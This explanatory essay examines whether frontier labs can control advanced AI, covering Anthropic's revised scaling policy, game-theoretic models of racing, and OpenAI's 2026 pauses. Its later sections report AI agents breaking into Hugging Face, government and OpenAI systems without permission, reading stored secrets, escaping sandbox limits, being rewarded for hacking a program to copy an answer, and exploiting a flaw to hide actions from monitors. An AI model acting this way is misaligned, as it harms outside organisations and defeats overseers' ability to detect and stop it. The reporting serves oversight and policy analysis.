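# Can AI labs control how advanced AI is developed and used?

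## What it would mean for a lab to control advanced AI

A *frontier lab*, or lab for short, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Their *frontier models* are general-purpose, so a single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same skills can help someone break into a network or make a poison, and the labs have responded with public promises about how they will develop, test and release their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated a *safety framework* in 2025. A safety framework is a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required protections. Most such promises are voluntary.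 How far a lab can keep them depends on what it can control, and its power over its own computers differs from its power over a competitor or a stranger who has a copy of its model.

### How a lab makes a model

A modern AI model is a *neural network*, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's *weights*. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. The model's skills are stored in the weights rather than written by hand, so anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

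Labs build an AI system in stages, starting by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In *pre-training*, the lab trains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way. In *post-training*, developers shape the model's behaviour by giving it good answers to imitate, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't. They also teach it to refuse harmful requests in this way. The lab then builds the model into a usable system, with a chat window, access to the web and perhaps a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers. After that, it gives people access, often starting with its own employees, and continues to monitor and update the system.

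Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why so few companies try. But the finished system is a computer file that can be copied for almost nothing. Even without the file, a rival can reproduce some of the system's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another.

### Closed services and downloadable weights

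A *closed* model stays on machines the developer controls. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and get answers back, but never hold the weights. The developer can therefore record requests, refuse them, block the accounts that sent them, and fix a fault for every user at once. Some closed services also let customers *fine-tune* a model (train it further on their own examples) without receiving the weights.

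An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer may still withhold the training data and code and put conditions in the licence, so these models are usually not "open source", though people often call them that.

This difference determines which safeguards survive. Filters and account checks are part of the service, so they no longer apply when someone runs the model elsewhere. Refusals learned in post-training stay in the weights, but a user can remove them by training the model further on harmful examples. The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep using it or post it again.

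A company may deliberately give up control of a model by releasing it openly, because it values the benefits more. According to Bengio and colleagues, open release lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, researchers examine the model directly, and developers adapt it to minority languages that attract little commercial investment. The company may also judge that keeping the model closed would only delay the spread of similar capabilities. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That figure describes late 2025 and rests on benchmark scores, which are an imperfect guide to practical use, but if it is roughly right, a lab that withholds a capability delays its wider availability by months.

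### What counts as control

The word "control" covers two separate worries. Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, distinguishes the spread of dangerous tools to malicious people from models that deceive their developers or evade their instructions. Engineers tend to have the second in mind. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it.

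*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding definition, which locates control in people and institutions. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They must also be held accountable if they fail to use that power when they should. Someone who can only warn, audit or recommend a halt does not have control in this sense.

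To control advanced AI, a lab needs both technical and institutional control. *Technical control* is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop the system. *Institutional control* means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. A lab might have a shutdown procedure that works but no employee who dares to order it. Or it might have a safety chief with full authority to withdraw a model whose copies already run on thousands of computers outside the lab's control. Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example from banking of powers that went unused. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern for years, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

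Timing matters most when a step cannot be undone. A lab can choose whether to publish a model's weights, but it cannot reverse that decision after publication, however good its monitoring is.

The definition is slanted, since three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. They also concede that the theories they cite do not establish that their measures would work. But one can accept the definition without accepting the measures. It is useful because it breaks a vague claim to be "in control" into parts that an outsider can look for: who noticed the problem, who was free to object, who could stop it, and whether there was still time to do so.

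### Four things a lab might control

A lab has the most direct control over *the pace of its own development*. It decides when to start a training run, how long to test the result and whether to release it. Legally, these decisions are its own, though it makes them under financial pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that run for years. A company with such commitments can still slow down, but doing so will be expensive.

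A lab can try to influence *the pace of others* by setting an example, proposing an agreement or asking for a law, but it cannot order a competitor to wait. If it stops alone, it may lose years of work and its place at the frontier while the rest of the industry continues, and the world may be no safer. This is the main difficulty with *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

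*Access* means who gets to use the model or hold its weights. A lab can restrict a new system to its staff, chosen partners or paying customers. It also has to prevent theft, and its ability to do so depends on how skilled the thief is. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they reported research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

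*Use* is what people do with a model once they have access to it. A customer with a valid account can disguise a request for help with fraud as ordinary business correspondence, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so a lab may know exactly who has access without knowing what they are doing with it.

A lab can succeed at one of these and still fail at the others. It could halt its own training, only for a competitor to publish a model with the same abilities, or it could guard its weights well while criminals used its public service every day.

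### Who else can act

*Rival labs* set much of the pace of development, and each can release a capability that another has decided to hold back. *Open-weight developers* include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States, but the category overlaps with the closed labs, since OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once such weights are released, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

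*Researchers and hobbyists* then modify the models, mostly for harmless or useful ends. Some find flaws that the developer missed. They also publish their modified versions, so a malicious user can use a model that someone else modified out of curiosity. *Criminals* want help with scams, blackmail and malicious software. They can get around the safeguards of a closed service or download a model that has none. *State hackers* can do the same and are far better equipped to steal weights.

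Governments can in principle bind every company within their borders, which no lab can do, but they often know less than the companies do. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that outside China's state-directed labs, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI. In 2023 Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major labs spend in a week. Control across borders faces political obstacles, because the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty and China will not let outside inspectors examine confidential weights and training methods. Governments also buy AI systems, and they can press a lab to supply what it would rather refuse.

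Goldstein concludes from this weakness of governments that only the AI companies can contain the risks they create. His argument has some merit, since the companies have the expertise and make the decisions. But his own plan, which he calls a long shot, shows how hard containing the risks would be. His proposed coalition of responsible labs would have to include the makers of open models, and he thinks rivalry with China must somehow be controlled too.

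### Why one weak point can be enough

Suppose that *n* actors can each release or misuse some dangerous capability, and that each does so with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A given actor refrains with probability 1 − *p*. All of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does not is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of misbehaving (*p* = 0.05), the chance that at least one does is 5 per cent with one actor, 23 per cent with five and about 64 per cent with twenty, even though each is very likely to behave. To bring the chance for twenty actors back to 5 per cent, *p* would have to fall to about 0.0026, roughly a twentieth of its original value.

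Harmful acts can happen even when every agent wants the common good, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows using the same formula. Each agent estimates the value of an act, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the act is actually harmful, whether it happens depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise with the number of agents. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. A single agent then wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about one half. Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well, because one upload makes them available to everyone and nobody can undo it.

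The same arithmetic applies to any joint promise to hold back. If a lab's restraint is worthwhile only when all nineteen other labs also hold back, and each does so with probability 0.95, the chance that they all will is about 38 per cent. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), a formal analysis of agreements that any single party can veto, gives an extreme example with 29 parties. If each party thinks any other is only 50 per cent likely to refrain from a veto, letting the deal pass makes sense only if the gain from it is some 270 million times what a veto secures. This figure should not be taken as a forecast, because it assumes that the parties form their expectations independently. The paper notes that communication or correlated expectations can change the result.

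The formula most often misleads by assuming that actors decide independently. A commenter under *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post that answers Bostrom's argument, pointed out that such reasoning fails when the noise in the actors' private information is not independent. Labs read the same research, run similar tests and copy one another. If all twenty actors in the example always made the same choice, the chance of any release would be 5 per cent, not 64, though all twenty would then release at once. If instead each released only when the others held back, the chance could be as high as 100 per cent. An average of 5 per cent per actor is therefore compatible with any overall chance from 5 to 100 per cent, depending on how the actors respond to each other.

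The formula also counts a hobbyist with a weak model and an intelligence service with stolen frontier weights as one actor each, though the intelligence service could do far more harm. "At least one" is the right test for a release that nobody can reverse. For fraud, the number and size of the crimes matter more than whether any occur, because each crime does its own damage. A lab that halves fraud has achieved a good deal even if some still gets through.

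In each case, we therefore need to ask whether the lab could control its own pace, the pace of others, access to the AI or its use. We also need to ask whether someone at the lab could detect the problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time, and whether that would have been enough if one actor outside the lab's control went ahead anyway. Where a contract or law ties duties to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), nobody can be sure when those duties begin, because the term has no agreed definition.

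## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was dropped

A lab controls its own pace more directly than anything else, but a promise to slow down is still hard to keep. The lab has to act on it when a model is nearly ready, computing bills are mounting and competitors are close behind. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to address this by writing down in advance the conditions under which it would pause. It withdrew the central part of that promise in February 2026, arguing that a lab that pauses alone may leave the world less safe.

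### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic called its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP ("scaling" here means training ever more powerful models). It consisted of *if-then commitments*: if a model could do a certain dangerous thing, the company had to have certain protections in place before going further.

For biological weapons, for example, the company first names a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must adopt stricter safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. If those safeguards aren't ready, the company pauses until they are.

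Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. In the original wording, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces the safety work, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the commitment as covering deployment as well as development.

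A rule like this helps employees who want to delay a launch, because they can point to a decision the company has already made. Some evidence suggests that it worked. In announcing the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build *classifiers*, programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous material. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards into force in May 2025, and says it applied them even when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

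Anthropic also loosened the rule over time. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a broader argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after overrunning the old limit by three days. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which a *jailbreak* (an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent) was more likely to cause than a theft. That argument is fair, but Anthropic was still able to rewrite a standard it had to meet.

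### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, for example, it recommends that a developer show that even users backed by leading states could not use the model, or stolen weights, to make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and report what it finds.

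Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these, for now, as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
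- **Everyone else is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

In the most likely situation, which falls between these two, rivals are close and at least one is careless or reveals too little for anyone to tell. Anthropic has not promised either to delay or to press on in that case. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in its policy change log that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the listed commitments do not cover. A company is free to pause without any policy, so the added wording describes Anthropic's intentions but does not commit it to anything.

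The revision relies more on publication. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, grades its own progress, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays bounties to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded this goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

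Anthropic's *Risk Reports* are due every three to six months and cover all public models, as well as internal models that add significant risk. Each must explain how a model might cause a catastrophe, what the tests found, which protections are in place, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. In the *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims and lists ways they could be wrong, including that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

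Anthropic may defend a risky model by arguing that rivals' systems already impose much of the danger. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic must publish what it knows about those rivals, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust can also require one.

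These procedures make it easier to notice a problem and to object. The Trust can also withhold its approval when a report relies heavily on the danger from rivals. But the outside reviewers have no power to stop anything, so the chief executive may carry on even after a reviewer publishes a damning assessment. Rosenbacke and colleagues count the power to stop as part of control.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

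Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is a *collective action problem*, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever other developers did, but the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one lab stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the lab that stopped may lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen and said it wanted to prepare for it.

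Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with human participants took so long that stronger models came out before the results did. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results persuade few people. Meanwhile, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

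Finally, a single company may be unable to put some safeguards for later levels in place on its own. Anthropic cites RAND, an American research organisation, which judged in a report that security able to stop the most capable attackers' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

An ambiguous threshold is a poor tool for persuading others, but ambiguity did not prevent Anthropic from binding itself, since by its own account it had applied safeguards without waiting for certainty. The security problem is more serious, because under the old rule a lab that couldn't build the required safeguard had to stop, perhaps for years. That is a reason to drop the rule only if stopping while others continued would do harm, so the case for the revision depends on the collective action problem.

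It is also unclear how firm the promise ever was. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a commitment it could not revise.

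### Exits in other companies' promises

OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

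Outsiders can check OpenAI's condition more easily than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's depends on a rival's public release, while Anthropic's depends on what the company believes about its own lead. OpenAI's safeguards also remain the default until it invokes the exception, but one reckless competitor is enough to let it do so.

A threshold can also be so lenient that it hardly constrains anyone. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework under which it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. The company reported a rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 that summer and 49 per cent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 in November. The newer model lied more often on the test but still met xAI's threshold.

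All three companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories agreed to define levels of risk they would regard as intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces the commitments, so a signatory can avoid an open breach by deciding that a risk is tolerable. Anthropic's new position is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the commitments, since it allows the company to go ahead with a model that poses high absolute risk if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's.

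### The race as a game

Whether a lab can reasonably promise to slow down depends on what it would do if it knew its rival was slowing too. Two simple games illustrate this. In each, two labs choose at the same time whether to slow down or race, and a higher number is better for the lab that receives it. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for most of what follows.

| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
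|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other slows down | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the lab gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the lab gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both slowed down.

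Trusting the rival to slow down doesn't give the lab a reason to slow down too. If the rival slows down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is therefore worth exactly 1 more, whatever the value of *p*. Even if an inspector proved that the rival had slowed down, the lab would still do better by racing, which would be worth 4 instead of 3.

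A fine of more than 1 for racing would change the payoffs so that slowing is the better choice in every case. Repeating the game can have the same effect. If each lab answers a breach by racing in every later round, slowing is the better choice for a lab that values the next round at more than a third of the present one. Inspection then becomes useful, because a lab can't punish a breach it hasn't seen. But the threat won't deter a lab that believes the winner of this round will be too far ahead to punish.

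The *assurance game* changes only two payoffs. Both labs now get 4 if both slow down, and a lab that races alone gets 3, perhaps because its managers expect to suffer from an accident like everyone else. A lab that is sure its rival will slow down prefers to slow down too, but it still races if it expects the rival to race, since 1 is better than 0. Slowing is worth 4*p* and racing 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so slowing is better whenever *p* exceeds one half. Here trust or verification can solve the problem by raising *p* above one half.

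Slowing down gets harder as the number of labs grows. Suppose a single lab that races is enough to leave the others with a payoff of 0. For a lab with nineteen rivals, slowing is then worthwhile only if each rival has a more than 96 per cent chance of holding back, so 95 per cent is too low.

Anthropic's argument for the revision shows only that slowing down alone is bad, which is true in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a lab would promise to match careful competitors, as Anthropic has, and would have no reason to break that promise once the others had slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to enforce the promise. Outsiders can't easily tell which game the labs are playing, because each lab has an interest in claiming that it would slow down if the others did. Fear of a shared catastrophe makes an assurance game more plausible, while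 the money at stake suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Labs may also have different payoffs, and one in a prisoner's dilemma will race even if all the others would rather slow down.

### Did the promise fail when it would have cost something?

Critics charge that Anthropic kept its promise only as long as doing so required little sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects mainly that the policy no longer contains a condition that could block a finished model's release, and that Anthropic commits to safety only when it is in the lead. Because the company can change the policy at any time, Mowshowitz concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust.

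The timing gives the charge some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. Anthropic thus withdrew the promise when it could see that it might have to keep it, and before anyone could see whether it would. But crossing the threshold would not alone have forced a pause. It would have required Anthropic to set out the risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them, and the company published a report on sabotage risk anyway. No public evidence shows that the old rule was about to block a particular model.

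Anthropic does sometimes make sacrifices for the sake of caution. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the revision in a list of complaints about the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of cautious decisions the company had made, including aggressive filtering of biological questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly. They are good evidence of the company's intentions, but the case for a binding promise was always that intentions may change under pressure.

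The policy faced a harder test in November 2026. By then Anthropic had several times redefined its research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, quotes an amended share prospectus in which the company said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected of future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met it.

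A few days earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had published two assessments based on confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

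The 2023 policy required a lab to pause if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Anthropic's plan at this threshold now consists of logging, security research, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports. Anthropic would have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore rarely be far enough ahead for the duty to delay to apply.

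### What a lone pause gives away

Anthropic replies to its critics that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. This argument depends on the payoff of 0 that both games assign to slowing down alone. If a lone pause did some good, by buying time or by leaving one fewer company advancing the frontier, the payoff might be 2. In the assurance game, slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so a lab wouldn't need to trust its rival to slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing down would at least be better than racing if the rival was already racing.

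The reply also depends on the assumption that the lab that pauses is more careful than the labs that overtake it. That may be true of Anthropic, but every lab can make the same claim about itself, and if they all act on it, they will all keep racing. The leading lab's pace also affects its rivals' pace, because a new model from one company gives the others something to copy and a reason to hurry.

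How much a lab loses to its rivals by pausing also depends on how long it pauses. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had also paused some of its training earlier that year, after its agents attacked another company. A lab whose rivals are a few months behind can pause for six weeks and probably keep its lead, but it would probably lose it by pausing for a year.

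*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's delay shows that it was willing to do so on this occasion, when it chose how much to give up. The argument against pausing alone is strong when the pause has no end date, but much weaker when a developer promises to stop for a fixed number of weeks whenever a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's commitments concerning competitors include no such promise.

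## OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked another company

Anthropic's promise concerned what a lab should do after a test shows that a model is dangerous. But a test can itself go wrong, and then someone at the lab has to notice and stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI *agents* (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. Over the next four months, OpenAI twice paused part of its training and also held back a model it had planned to release. It did so without a binding agreement among the labs to slow down.

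### What the staff saw

OpenAI had its first warning in May, when an internal team noticed agents going online without permission, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers didn't understand the wider significance of this traffic until an audit in July. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to the agents, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

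The June decision is harder to excuse than the confusion in May, because an alarm had gone off, people had found the cause, and they could have ended the test. Still, this was a cybersecurity evaluation, so the staff had reason to expect suspicious activity and may have thought the test was working as intended. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

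OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had concentrated on models in use internally and on its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and it shut down a service it used for training, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's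 servers. Inside OpenAI they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A lab that notices an attack late may therefore be unable to fully trust its own monitoring tools.

### How long others waited to hear

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion a day after finding it in its own systems, but it was slower in other cases. In June, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. Until a lab warns a system's owner, the owner may have no reason to check its records or change its passwords.

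On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was investigating several incidents from the summer in which agents had behaved unexpectedly while gathering and sharing information from US government websites. In one, agents found digital keys that gave access to data at the Department of Education but retrieved only public information, according to the Norwegian news report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in Teknisk Ukeblad. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

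In September, OpenAI tried to make disclosure more regular by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for investigating and disclosing unwanted model behaviour, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI still decides what to report, unless outsiders can compel it to hand over evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

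### The summer pause

OpenAI had reason to pause both the test that had gone wrong and the training of its models. The models learn partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different approaches and the developer rewards those that succeed. OpenAI's investigation found that some models had been rewarded for getting round obstacles in ways the company had not intended. One was supposed to recreate a program, but it broke into the original, copied the answer and was rewarded. More reinforcement learning could strengthen this tendency.

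Another reason was OpenAI's next model, Astra. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which a model could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It described the pause in the past tense, so the public apparently learned of it only after it had ended. The largest planned run was still on hold then. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

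Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, but the company had already withdrawn a model from its own staff. OpenAI's post on long-running models describes how, during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the company saw behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access until it had written new tests and strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI noticed the problem early because few people were using the model and someone was watching.

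The most useful change from the summer pause may be a new rule for alarms. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

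OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That speed would have made no difference in June, because the staff decided against stopping. The new monitoring also relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's earlier research found that this method doesn't catch all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

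### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

The new monitoring system soon caught a real escape. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no direct internet access and its training already penalised such behaviour. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In the spring and summer, OpenAI had needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing. This incident was less serious, but the company responded with a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. It also decided never to restart the affected training run.

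OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It would therefore have started on 20 September, the day of the escape. The escape fits the dates better than the incidents on US government websites, which some news reports linked to the pause because OpenAI announced both on 25 September.

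During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training, but did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

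In late September, on the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) credits the news to The Wall Street Journal. The decision may be the best evidence that the company can restrain itself, because it acted on its own tests before any customer had the model. The worse results also show how quickly progress on safety can be lost from one version to the next. In OpenAI's earlier tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the first Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of tests.

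In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI described the decision as a postponement to gain time to meet its safety criteria. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the day before, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The company thus skipped one version and released the next within two months.

### Anthropic searches its own records

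After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of what its models had written and done during evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and accessed real organisations' systems without permission. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts. At that rate, a break-in is unlikely in any single test, but a lab that runs well over 100,000 tests can expect a few.

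Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching records it already held. It could have searched them sooner, but did so only after learning from a rival's accident what to look for.

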